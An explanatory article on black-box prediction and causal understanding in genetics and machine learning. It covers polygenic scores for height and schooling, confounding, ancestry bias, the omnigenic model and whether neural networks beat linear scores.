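# Black-box prediction without mechanistic understanding in genetics and machine learning

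## Predicting an outcome and knowing what causes it

Statistical prediction uses a rule fitted to earlier cases to estimate an outcome that nobody has observed yet. The rule can work well even when nobody knows what causes the outcome. For example, in *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*, a score that adds up 3,198 small DNA differences accounted for 31.6% of the variation in adult height among 158,951 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Yet most of the DNA differences that geneticists have linked to complex traits lie outside the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and their functions are unknown, according to *An integrative approach to prioritize candidate causal genes for complex traits*, a paper on cattle.

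A forecast can therefore succeed while the biology behind it is mostly unknown, which leaves open how much its success reveals about causes. Neural networks make that question harder to answer. A height score is a sum that a patient person could work out on paper. A network that analyzes medical scans may pass each image through millions of adjustable numbers, and people who can inspect all of them still cannot follow how they produce a diagnosis.

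### Terms for prediction and for cause

A *predictor* is a fitted rule that forecasts an outcome from measurements. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes one he built as a consultant in the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a compound breaks into. Chemists could do this by hand, but there were too few of them. Breiman's predictor was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time.

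He had 30,000 compounds of known structure, fitted the tree on 25,000 and kept 5,000 to test it. A test on cases not used in the fitting is called a *held-out test*. It helps detect overfitting, which can happen when a flexible rule matches chance patterns in the data used to fit it and then fails on new data.

For outcomes that vary by degree, the usual measure of success is *variance explained*, or R², which is the share of the differences between people in a trait that a predictor accounts for statistically. The 31.6% for height is an R². The word "explained" can mislead. Shmueli (2010) points out in *To Explain or to Predict?* that R² indicates the strength of an association and carries no information about cause. Even an R² that sounds high can leave a lot of scatter around the predictions. Plomin and von Stumm (2021) note in *Polygenic scores* that an R² of 10% corresponds to a correlation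 of only 0.32. Predictions for individuals are therefore imprecise even where high and low scorers differ widely on average.

A common measure for predictors of yes-or-no outcomes is the *AUC*, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a scan-reading program has an AUC of 0.8, it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it four times in five. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a program with a high AUC can still put the cutoff between "sick" and "healthy" in a bad place.

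A *mechanism* consists of the parts, and the causal steps between them, that produce an outcome. In a dividing cell, for example, the activity of one protein complex rises past a threshold and triggers division. The same activity also triggers the destruction of part of the complex, which makes the activity fall again.

A *confounder* is a third factor that makes a measurement and an outcome vary together without either causing the other. Plomin and von Stumm give the standard example from genetics. In a mixed population, DNA differences between people of Asian and non-Asian ancestry would predict who eats with chopsticks, even though culture is the cause.

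*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a predictor was fitted on and those it is used on. This difference is large in genetics. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (Watson, 2021) reports that people of white European ancestry make up about 16% of the world's population but nearly 80% of the subjects in the studies behind genetic scores. A clinic with patients of other ancestries is therefore often applying a score to people unlike those who supplied the data.

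### From a DNA difference to a polygenic score

A *variant*, or single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), is a position in DNA where people commonly differ by one letter, so that some carry an A where others carry a G. Everyone has two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a particular letter at that position. This count is the raw measurement used below.

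A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) tests many variants, one at a time, for a statistical association with a trait. Researchers need no theory about what any variant does. Behavioural geneticists used to pick "candidate genes" that seemed likely to matter, and Plomin and von Stumm observe that the field succeeded in finding DNA differences only after it abandoned that approach. A GWAS produces a list of positions in the genome, each with an estimated effect. Well under 5% of the variants that such studies link to disease fall in protein-coding sequence, according to *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets*. Such sequence makes up only about 1.5% of the genome, so the low share is not very surprising, but it means that the list seldom identifies a protein directly.

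Nearby variants are correlated because they tend to be inherited together. This correlation, called *linkage disequilibrium*, is the main reason an association does not identify a *causal variant*, meaning one whose change would itself change the trait. A variant that has no effect on the trait but is inherited with a causal one will show the same association. *Prioritization of causal genes from genome-wide association studies by Bayesian data integration* describes blocks of correlated variants within which statistics often cannot identify the causal one. Identifying the causal variant may still leave the gene uncertain, because at most locations the variant lies between genes. Biologists think it regulates one of the neighbouring genes, but the GWAS gives no direct evidence about which.

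A *polygenic score* is a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants, with weights estimated from association studies. Linkage disequilibrium does little harm to its predictions, at least within one population, because a variant correlated with the causal one predicts nearly as well. Unlike most predictors, the score is based on inherited DNA, which later events don't change, so Plomin and von Stumm can rule out that the trait caused the score. They can't rule out confounding this way, because the chopsticks score is also based on inherited DNA and is still confounded.

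### Two different things not to know

Someone with a model that predicts well may not know what the model computes, or may not know what causes the outcome. Breiman drew both nature and the fitted model as black boxes that turn inputs into outcomes, and he thought the model was only slightly easier to understand than nature. People can understand either one without understanding the other. In the table below, an *opaque* model is one whose computation people cannot follow, even when they can see every parameter.

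| Predictor | What the model computes | What causes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score for height | Readable: a weighted sum | Mostly unexplained |
| Image classifier for a disease | Opaque | Mostly unexplained |
| Neural network trained on planetary orbits | Opaque | Known: the law of gravitation |
| Textbook formula for a falling stone | Readable | Known: the same law |

Even a complete understanding of how a model makes its predictions may not reveal what causes the outcome, because many different models can predict it about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give four accounts of one event. Suppose a researcher has 30 measurements and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, each implying that different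 measurements matter. The same happens with neural networks. When Breiman trained one small network 100 times from random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

Models built from real biology have the same problem. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compared two models of the frog-embryo cell-division rhythm described above. The detailed model has 13 free parameters, each representing a step in the chemistry. The small one has three, because it replaces most of that chemistry with a switching curve that experimenters had measured directly. Both reproduce the rhythm. The researchers then tested which rates of protein production and breakdown fit the observed period. In the detailed model, adjusting the other parameters could make about 85% of the scanned combinations fit, compared with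 about 2% in the small model.

The detailed model predicts the timing correctly, but its users can learn almost nothing about the rates from it. Gelens and colleagues conclude that a model can be trustworthy for forecasting but uninformative about causes, because if the output hardly depends on most of the parameters, errors in them barely affect the forecast, and a good forecast is no evidence that they are right.

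### Forecasting, choosing and intervening

Whether it matters that the cause is unknown depends on how the prediction will be used. A single school inspection rating, for example, can serve three purposes. Ratings by Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, account for about 4% of the variance in test results at age 16. Plomin and von Stumm cite this figure to show that people will act on even a weak predictor.

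An official who only wants to forecast next year's results can use the ratings without asking why they correlate with results, as long as the correlation holds for another year.

A parent choosing among existing schools also needs to know that the school itself contributes to children's results, but doesn't need to know how. If highly rated schools do well partly because of the children who already go there, moving a child from a lower-rated school to one of them will not improve that child's results by the full difference between the schools.

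A head teacher who wants to intervene and raise the school's results has to know which feature of the school produces them. The rating is almost useless for this on its own. The corresponding steps in genetics are estimating a person's height, then selecting which animals to breed from, then editing DNA. Editing a variant that merely sits near the causal one would leave the trait unchanged.

The statistician David Cox made a similar distinction in a comment printed with Breiman's article. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10% would affect US cancer rates. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly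 tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

### The argument among statisticians

Cox was replying to a polemic by Breiman, who had left academic probability and spent thirteen years consulting before he joined Berkeley. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he estimated at 98% of the profession, assumes that a specified random process generated the data, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman argued that the majority's conclusions are about the model's mechanism, so they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. He advised statisticians to pursue predictive accuracy first and try to understand the reasons for it afterwards.

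He also made the stronger claim that more accurate models yield more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method that is easy to interpret, reduced that to 17.4%, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) reduced it to 12.3%. Measurements 7 and 11 stood out as important in the regression, but 12 and 17 did in the forest, and either of these two alone gave the forest nearly all its predictive power.

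That is good evidence that the regression had missed the informative measurements, but much weaker evidence about hepatitis itself. Measurements 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and either could replace the other. The forest does not show which of them plays a part in the disease, or whether both merely reflect something else. Bradley Efron, who had analysed the same patients years earlier, asked in his comment in what sense such variables are "important".

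Nine years later, Shmueli argued more calmly that explaining and predicting are different tasks, and that the difference affects every step of the work, from how much data to collect to how to judge the result. Many fields conflated the two. She and Otto Koppius had searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which included proper predictive modelling or testing. A typical error was to compute R² on the data used for fitting and call it predictive power.

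Her most striking point is that the true model can be the worse predictor. The expected squared error of a forecast splits into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the scatter that would remain even under a perfect model. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from estimating its parameters on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries to drive the bias to zero, but someone who only wants to predict it cares about the total error and may accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

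Take an outcome that truly depends on two measurements, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ has a small effect β₂. Leaving x₂ out makes the model false. It nevertheless lowers the expected error whenever

σ² > β₂² × S

where σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the variation in x₂, summed over the sample, that x₁ cannot reproduce. Suppose σ² is 4, β₂ is 0.1 and S is 100. The right-hand side is then 1, and the false model predicts better. With ten times as many cases S would be about 1,000 and the right-hand side 10, and the true model would win. Noisy data, weak effects, correlated measurements and small samples all favour the false model, and genetic data often have several of these at once.

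This shows that accurate prediction does not prove a model true, but Breiman's stronger claim can still serve as a rule of thumb, since a model that hardly beats guessing the same outcome every time is a poor guide to anything. Shmueli also uses the cruder example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown its theory to be wrong. She proposed rating every model on two separate dimensions, explanatory power and predictive accuracy, and asked researchers to report both. She also saw scientific uses for pure prediction, for instance as a benchmark. If an opaque model forecasts far better than the best theory, the theory has missed something in the data.

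Geneticists face the same split when they use one method for two purposes. Bzdok and Ioannidis (2019), in *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine*, observe that linear regression uses the same arithmetic whether the aim is to find which variants contribute to a trait or to predict who has it. They also observe that the variants that pass the test for contributing to a trait are often not the best ones for predicting it.

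### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain, in terms people understand, what a model computes and how. Its findings are directly about the model, and we need further evidence that the model has captured the real relationship before we can draw conclusions about the world from them.

Watson distinguishes two ways to understand how a model makes predictions. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a linear equation with few terms or a short list of if-then rules. For others, researchers train the model and then use a second method to explain its predictions. For images, this often produces a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. Many such explanations are local. For example, a simple equation fitted around one patient's prediction may describe the model well for similar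 patients without showing how it works for others.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations of the second kind are good enough when lives are at stake. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using only readable models in such settings. Watson and co-authors have replied that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Their argument depends on knowing those outcomes. Accuracy on a held-out test does not measure them, because the held-out patients come from the same source as the training patients and nobody has yet changed their treatment on the model's advice.

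## Height: a polygenic score built from thousands of variants

Height is a common test case for polygenic scores because it is easy to measure and highly heritable, meaning that inherited differences account for much of the variation between people. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined 281 studies covering about 5.4 million people, three-quarters of them of mainly European ancestry. They found 12,111 variants associated with height, largely independently of one another. A score made from these variants explained about 40% of the variance in height in European-ancestry samples, but only about 10–20% in samples of other ancestries.

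### From single associations to a weighted sum

The work starts with one regression per variant. For each variant in turn, researchers fit an equation of this form:

height = a + b × x + (age, sex and ancestry terms) + error

Here x is a person's count of one of the two letters (0, 1 or 2), and b estimates how much taller people are, on average, for each extra copy. Yengo and colleagues tested 1,385,132 variants this way. They accepted an association only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests. The threshold has to be strict because, with so many tests, about 69,000 variants would pass by chance at the 1-in-20 level common in other fields.

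The ancestry terms guard against the kind of confounding in the chopsticks example. Without them, any letter that is more common in a taller region would appear to raise height. The terms are *principal components*, the main directions along which the participants' DNA differs overall. Including them in the regression means that it in effect compares people of similar ancestry. Yengo and colleagues also analysed five broad ancestry groups separately before combining the results.

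The score must also account for correlations between neighbouring variants. About 18% of the tested variants, or roughly 250,000, passed the threshold in the combined analysis, and a score that added them all up would count the same effects many times. Suppose two neighbouring variants are equally common and have a correlation of 0.8, and only the first affects height, by 0.30 cm per copy. In separate regressions, the first shows an effect of 0.30 cm and the second a spurious 0.24 cm. Someone with two copies of both variants would get 1.08 cm from the score instead of 0.60 cm. A single regression that includes both variants gives the correct effects, 0.30 cm and 0. Yengo and colleagues approximated such joint regressions across the genome, using correlations measured in about 350,000 UK Biobank participants, and this cut the list to 12,111 variants.

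The estimated effects also contain sampling error, which builds up when a score adds many of them. Dudbridge (2013), in *Power and Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Risk Scores*, examined a breast cancer score that other researchers had built from 161,702 variants and only 2,287 people. Its AUC never exceeded 0.53, barely better than guessing. He calculated that a score using the same variants could reach 0.89 with an infinitely large sample if the variants captured all the genetic influence on the disease, or 0.79 if they captured half.

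Collecting data from more people reduces this noise. Researchers can also shrink the weights. The crudest way is to drop every variant with weak evidence, which sets its weight to zero. Better methods pull all the weights towards zero, the uncertain ones most. For example, *penalised regression* fits all the variants together and adds a penalty for large weights, so a variant keeps a weight only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. *Efficient Implementation of Penalized Regression for Genetic Risk Prediction* compares the two approaches on the same 350,000 people. In about 24,000 others, the score that dropped weak variants had a correlation of about 0.55 with true height, and the penalised score had a correlation of about 0.66, which raised the variance explained from about 31% to 43%.

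The final step is the sum itself:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Each w is a variant's weight, each x is the person's letter count at that variant, and m is the number of variants. Here is an invented score with three variants and two women, where the counts are of the letter associated with greater height:

| Variant | Weight (cm per copy) | Anna's copies | Anna's contribution | Clara's copies | Clara's contribution |
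|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.65** | | **0.30** |

Anna's predicted height is 0.35 cm greater than Clara's. The real score uses the same arithmetic with 12,111 rows. Yengo and colleagues also made a larger score from about 1.1 million variants with shrunken weights, which explained 44.7% of the variance in height in European-ancestry samples. Most of those variants have no convincing association with height on their own.

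### What 40% means for one person

All these figures come from held-out tests. Yengo and colleagues measured the European-ancestry figure in 14,587 people from UK Biobank and 14,058 from another cohort.

An R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63. Suppose that heights among adults of one sex have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm. A person whose score is one standard deviation above average then has a predicted height 0.63 × 6.5 ≈ 4.1 cm above average. Actual heights scatter around that prediction with a standard deviation of 6.5 × √0.60 ≈ 5.0 cm, so about two-thirds of people with this score will be within 5 cm of the predicted height, and about one in five will be shorter than average.

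The average height of a child's parents predicts the child's height about as well as the polygenic score does. In 981 families, it explained 43.8% of the variance in the children's height. Combining it with the child's score on 9,863 variants, found in the European-ancestry data alone, raised this to 54.2%. The score improves the prediction because it can differ between siblings, who inherit different variants but have the same parental average.

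A score built from common variants leaves out rare variants and non-genetic causes of height, but its large errors can help researchers decide whom to examine for them. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* found 244 people among 158,951 whose height was far from the prediction of a 3,198-variant score. Of these, 150 were unexpectedly short. Their odds of carrying a rare, disabling variant in one of six genes known to cause short stature were about 78 times those of people whose height matched the prediction. A wider set of 238 growth-disorder genes showed no clear excess. The unexpectedly short people were also more likely to live in deprived areas, which suggests that some of the errors have causes outside the genome.

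### Why stand-ins work, and where they fail

If a neighbour's correlation with a causal variant is r, the neighbour captures r² of the variance that the causal variant produces, or 81% when r is 0.9.

But the correlation depends on a population's history and can be much weaker in other populations. Suppose it is 0.5 in a second population where the causal variants and their effects are the same. The neighbour then captures only 25% of the causal variant's contribution, compared with 81% in the first population. If every variant in the score lost accuracy in this proportion and nothing else changed, a score that explained 40% of the variance in the first population would explain 40 × 0.25 / 0.81, or about 12%, in the second.

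A variant's contribution to the variance in height also depends on how common its letter is. If the variant has effect b and its letter has frequency p, it contributes 2p(1 − p)b², which is 0.50b² at a frequency of 50% and 0.18b² at 10%. The same effect therefore accounts for about a third as much variance at the lower frequency, because fewer people differ in that letter.

The measured loss is about as large as in the invented example. The 12,111-variant score explained an average of 10.8% of the variance in two samples of people with African ancestry. The ancestry of the people used to estimate the weights also matters. Yengo and colleagues found only 453 associated variants when they used just the 293,593 participants of mainly African ancestry, but a score built from these variants explained 8.5% of the variance in the African-ancestry samples. The 9,863-variant score, built from data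 on more than 4 million Europeans, explained 5.9% in one of those samples and 7.0% in the other.

Yengo and colleagues found good evidence that differences in biology are not the main reason for the loss. The estimated effects of the associated variants agreed well between ancestry groups, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.99. More than 91% of the associations in the non-European groups lay within 100,000 DNA letters of one found in Europeans, compared with 55% for randomly chosen variants of a similar type.

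They also calculated how much accuracy the score would lose if Europeans and Africans had the same causal variants with the same effects, and differed only in letter frequencies and the correlations between neighbouring variants. Using sequenced genomes from 503 Europeans and 661 people of African ancestry, they found that these differences could explain up to about 84% of the actual loss. The calculation assumes shared causes and can't prove them, so the argument also relies heavily on the agreement between the estimated effects. The remaining loss may come from differences in heritability, or from effects that depend on other genes or on the environment.

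Individual variants can still be hard to interpret. One variant inside the gene *PAWR* is clearly associated with height in the African-ancestry group but has almost no association in the European-ancestry group. The height-increasing letter has a frequency of 23% in the first group and 84% in the second. The variant's effect may differ between the groups, or the variant may be correlated with a nearby causal variant in only one of them.

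Height may also be an easy case. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* (Kaplan and Fullerton, 2022) treats the poor transfer of polygenic scores in general as unexplained. The possible reasons it lists include non-genetic risk factors and gene-environment interactions.

Scores for body-mass index (weight divided by the square of height) are a useful recent check because weight depends more obviously than height on how people live. *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) used data from up to 5.1 million people. Its best score explained 17.6% of the variance among Europeans in UK Biobank and 16% among East Asian Americans, but only 5.1% and 6.3% in two African American samples and 2.2% in rural Uganda.

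Correlations between neighbouring variants probably contribute to that decline, but the groups also live in very different circumstances. Obesity affected 4.3% of the Ugandan participants and more than 45% of every ancestry group in one of the American cohorts. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations. Using data from several ancestries does improve prediction. Among UK Biobank participants of African ancestry, a combination of five ancestry-specific scores explained 7.2% of the variance, 2.6 times as much as a score built from African-ancestry data alone.

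### What the study revealed about growth

Yengo and colleagues compared European-ancestry studies of increasing size to see what larger samples add. The last column of this table gives the share of the genome within 35,000 letters of an associated variant.

| People (maximum) | Associated variants | Share of genome nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
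| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

Prediction accuracy had begun to level off. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people added more than 2,800 variants to the list but raised the variance explained by less than 2.7 percentage points.

Yengo and colleagues used two standard programs to test whether the genes near associated variants belong unusually often to known pathways or functional groups. They found the same broad groups at every sample size, even the smallest, so the thousands of variants found later greatly improved height prediction but did little to change which groups were identified.

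The variants tend to cluster, and the denser clusters lie disproportionately near 462 genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. The densest, with 25 separate associations within 100,000 DNA letters of one another, is beside *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature. Neither the regressions nor the sum used any information about bones, so this pattern is evidence that the associations reflect the biology of growth. As a control, the researchers tested the same regions for body-mass index and found no such concentration of genetic influence.

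The study generally did not identify the causal variants, the genes they act through, or how those genes affect a child's growth. The associated regions average about 90,000 letters of DNA in length and often contain several signals, and up to 31% of the associated variants lie more than 50,000 letters from any gene. Yengo and colleagues used data on gene activity to nominate likely genes, but the available data often did not cover the tissues that matter for height. They describe identifying genes and mechanisms as a key bottleneck for all such studies. Tracing even one variant to its effect requires separate laboratory work.

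### The omnigenic model and its critics

In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many genes of small effect could together produce a continuously varying trait such as height. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* reports that the number of genes involved remained uncertain for most of the century. Association studies then began to show that the number was surprisingly large, and biologists had to explain why so many parts of the genome affect one trait.

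In 2017, the geneticists Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed the *omnigenic model* to explain why associations with height, schizophrenia and other traits are spread across the genome instead of clustering in genes with an obvious role in the trait. They suggested that each trait has a limited number of "core" genes that act on it directly. In their model, the other genes active in the same cells are "peripheral", but cells regulate their genes through dense networks, so a change in almost any active gene slightly alters the activity of some core gene.

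According to *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, which summarises the proposal, the other active genes, called peripheral genes, may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their tiny effects can add up to more than those of the core genes. At 100 to 1, if variants in an average core gene contributed 20 times as much to the variance as those in an average peripheral gene, the peripheral genes would still contribute five times as much in total.

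A rival explanation is that most traits depend on several processes, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood lipids, body fat and the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later paper by proponents of the omnigenic model, says this is part of the answer. But it also reports that even the level of urate, a single substance in the blood, can be hugely polygenic, so splitting a disease into simpler processes doesn't fully explain why so many variants affect it.

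If the model is right, finding causal variants may be less rewarding than geneticists had hoped. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* discusses what it means to call a variant causal when its effect is so small and reaches the trait through so many intermediate genes. Current laboratory tests may also be too coarse to detect such effects.

Opinions of the omnigenic model differ widely. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* calls it "now well-supported". *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports criticism that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that research should not focus on core genes alone. The division into core and peripheral genes is also hard to test, because unless researchers specify a trait's core genes in advance, they can later call any gene core if it is found to have a strong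 effect.

The height data support part of the model. Yengo and colleagues found that regions covering about 21% of the genome account for essentially all of the common-variant influence on height in Europeans, and for more than 90% in the other groups. Regions around randomly chosen variants with similar properties accounted for only about 27%. So, at least for common variants, the influence is not spread evenly over the genome, contrary to the model's claim that most 100,000-letter stretches contribute to height. But there are 7,209 of these regions, far too many for a short list of growth genes, and they cluster near genes for growth disorders, roughly as one would expect if some genes are closer to the trait than others.

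### False signs of natural selection

Evolutionary geneticists have used polygenic scores to test whether natural selection made some populations taller than others. If the populations' average scores differ by more than random changes in letter frequencies would produce, the researchers infer that selection favoured height-increasing letters in one of the populations. This use is far more sensitive to ancestry bias than forecasting is.

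Suppose that northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans because of diet, and that the ancestry adjustment removes nearly all, but not all, of this difference. Each letter that is more common in the north then gets a weight that is too high by, say, 0.002 cm, which nobody would notice at a single variant. If the score has 10,000 variants and northerners carry on average 0.1 more copies of the northern letter at each one, the errors add up to 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 2 cm because they all point the same way. Errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 0.02 cm. A researcher could easily mistake the 2 cm gap for the result of selection.

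In 2019, Berg and colleagues reported that the evidence for selection on height was weaker when they used data from UK Biobank. The same year, Sohail and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated selection because the underlying association studies had not fully corrected for ancestry. Kaplan and Fullerton conclude more generally that a bias that is small at each variant can add up across a score, and that adjusting for principal components does not always remove it.

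A held-out test may not reveal this bias. If the new cases come from the same mixture of northerners and southerners, the biased weights will even improve the predictions, because they partly identify who grew up in the north. Yengo and colleagues checked their results for this bias and found little of it. Their score also explained about 33% of the variance in height differences between siblings, who share their ancestry.

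### Linear sums and neural networks

A polygenic score adds up the effects of variants as if each acted separately, although genes in a cell interact constantly. Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, calls this additivity an idealisation, a deliberate misrepresentation that may be legitimate for some purposes but not others. A neural network can in principle learn interactions, so one might expect it to predict much better.

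So far, neural networks usually haven't predicted traits better than linear scores. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 28 traits using data from 125,000 UK Biobank participants, some of whom they held out for testing. They ran each network with and without its nonlinear steps. Without them, it could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. With genetic data alone, the nonlinear version had a median advantage of about 7% in variance explained. But it reached only about 93% of the accuracy of existing linear scores, even though the researchers had built those scores' weights into the networks' input.

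Part of the reason is that a sum can capture much of the effect of an interaction. Suppose two variants are each carried independently by half of a population, and people grow 1 cm taller only if they carry both. Carriers of each variant are on average 0.5 cm taller than people without it, and adding these two effects accounts for two-thirds of the variance that the interaction produces. A linear score can therefore predict height well even where the biology is not additive, so its success is poor evidence that genes act separately.

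A network's advantage is poor evidence of interaction too, because of linkage disequilibrium. Suppose a causal letter missing from the data occurs mainly on stretches of DNA with an A at one neighbouring variant and a G at another. The pair is a good stand-in for the missing letter, though neither neighbour is on its own. A network that learns the pair will predict height better, and the two neighbours will seem to interact even though neither affects height.

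Kelemen and colleagues simulated traits in which every variant acted separately. When they hid some causal variants, nonlinear networks had a 1.6% advantage over networks that could only add effects together, measured relative to a standard linear score. After they corrected for correlations between neighbouring variants, the advantage fell to 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even for simulated traits that consisted entirely of interactions, the nonlinear networks gained only about 10%.

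Some results for networks are more favourable. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* (2024) introduces PRS-Net, which calculates a small score for each gene and combines them along a map of known interactions between proteins. Compared with the baseline methods, it improved the variance explained by 8.5% for height and 11.6% for body-mass index. These are relative gains, so an 8.5% improvement on a score that explained 40% of the variance would bring it to about 43%. Scrambling the protein map reduced accuracy in disease prediction, which suggests the map carries useful information.

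However, that doesn't show that the gain comes from interactions between variants. PRS-Net also learns from UK Biobank participants' data how much weight to give each gene, which could improve a forecast even if the genes' effects just added up. Comparing it with a version that can only add effects, as Kelemen and colleagues did with their networks, would test this more directly. According to the PRS-Net paper, earlier nonlinear scores had often done no better than linear ones, and in many cases worse.

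The clearest gains are for autoimmune diseases. PRS-Net's developers tested it on eight diseases, and it improved most on the baselines for ulcerative colitis and multiple sclerosis. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports that a deep model beat a penalised linear one by 0.04 in AUC for type 1 diabetes. Interactions are more plausible in these diseases than in height, because geneticists had already reported that variants in the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise foreign material, have non-additive effects on the risk of autoimmune disease.

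## Schooling and cognitive ability: scores that also capture family and society

Polygenic scores also predict how long people stay in education, and the predictions look impressive at the extremes. Plomin and von Stumm report that 25% of people in the lowest tenth of a score for years of schooling go to university, compared with 75% of those in the highest tenth. Researchers build such a score much as they build one for height, but its weights are harder to interpret. Families, regions and institutions affect schooling far more than they affect height, and the weights capture some of that influence.

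### How a variant can predict schooling without acting in the pupil

Parents give their children both DNA and a home, and a GWAS that measures only the children's DNA cannot separate their effects. Suppose a DNA letter makes adults slightly more inclined to read to their children but does nothing in the children, and each copy that either parent carries adds 0.01 years to the child's schooling. Children with more copies tend to have parents with more copies, so the GWAS will associate each copy in the child with 0.01 extra years of schooling, as if the letter had acted in the child's brain. Geneticists call this effect of the parents' DNA *genetic nurture*.

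The term "genetic nurture" may overstate the role of parenting. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites work by Nivard and colleagues (2024) in which the genes of aunts, uncles and other relatives could account for the whole genetic nurture effect on school achievement. If so, the variants may mostly mark families that have had more education and wealth for several generations.

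Population structure, the source of the chopsticks problem, can also bias a GWAS of schooling, for instance if one region has had better schools for generations. Gusev reports that a schooling score fitted to white British people explained 3.0% of the variance in schooling among other British people, 1.6% among people from Poland and almost none among people from Nigeria. A score for a cognitive test explained 2.6% in the British sample and 0.6% in the Polish one. Correlations between neighbouring variants differ fairly little between Britain and Poland, so they are unlikely to explain such a steep fall. Gusev suspects that the scores partly captured British social circumstances.

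The remaining route is *assortative mating*, the tendency of people to have children with partners who resemble them. Partners' levels of education correlate at about 0.48. Suppose that well-educated people also tended to marry tall people. Their children would inherit letters that help at school together with letters that increase height more often than by chance, and the height letters would appear to affect schooling in a GWAS even though they do not. When well-educated people marry each other, letters that do affect schooling also become correlated, so the estimated effect of each one includes part of the others' effects.

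### Siblings and the lottery at conception

A parent who carries the DNA letter A at some position on one copy of a chromosome and G on the other passes on only one of them, and chance decides which. This is similar to a randomised drug trial, where chance decides who gets the drug, so patients' wealth or motivation cannot influence the assignment. Full siblings have the same parents and ancestry, and usually the same home, so any difference between their genetic scores comes from which letters each happened to inherit.

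The sibling design uses that fact in a simple regression:

schooling₁ − schooling₂ = δ × (score₁ − score₂) + error

Here δ is the within-family effect, the extra schooling associated with one extra unit of score when researchers compare siblings. It estimates the *direct genetic effect*, the effect of people's inherited variants on their own trait. The corresponding slope among unrelated people, β, also includes associations that arise through parents, regions and mating. For the invented reading letter, β is 0.01 and δ is zero, because two siblings share the same parents, so the parents' number of copies is the same for both.

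In the parent–child design, researchers also measure the parents' DNA and include it in the regression. Given the parents' DNA, chance determines which parts of it the child inherits. The DNA that the parents did not pass on serves as a control because it cannot act in the child's body. If it predicts the child's schooling, it must do so through the family or through a correlation with something else.

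The analogy with a drug trial has limits. Children inherit DNA in long stretches, so thousands of neighbouring letters are passed on together, and a sibling comparison can't show which one matters. Siblings also influence each other. And the comparison isn't blinded, because parents and teachers can see the effects of a child's DNA and respond to them.

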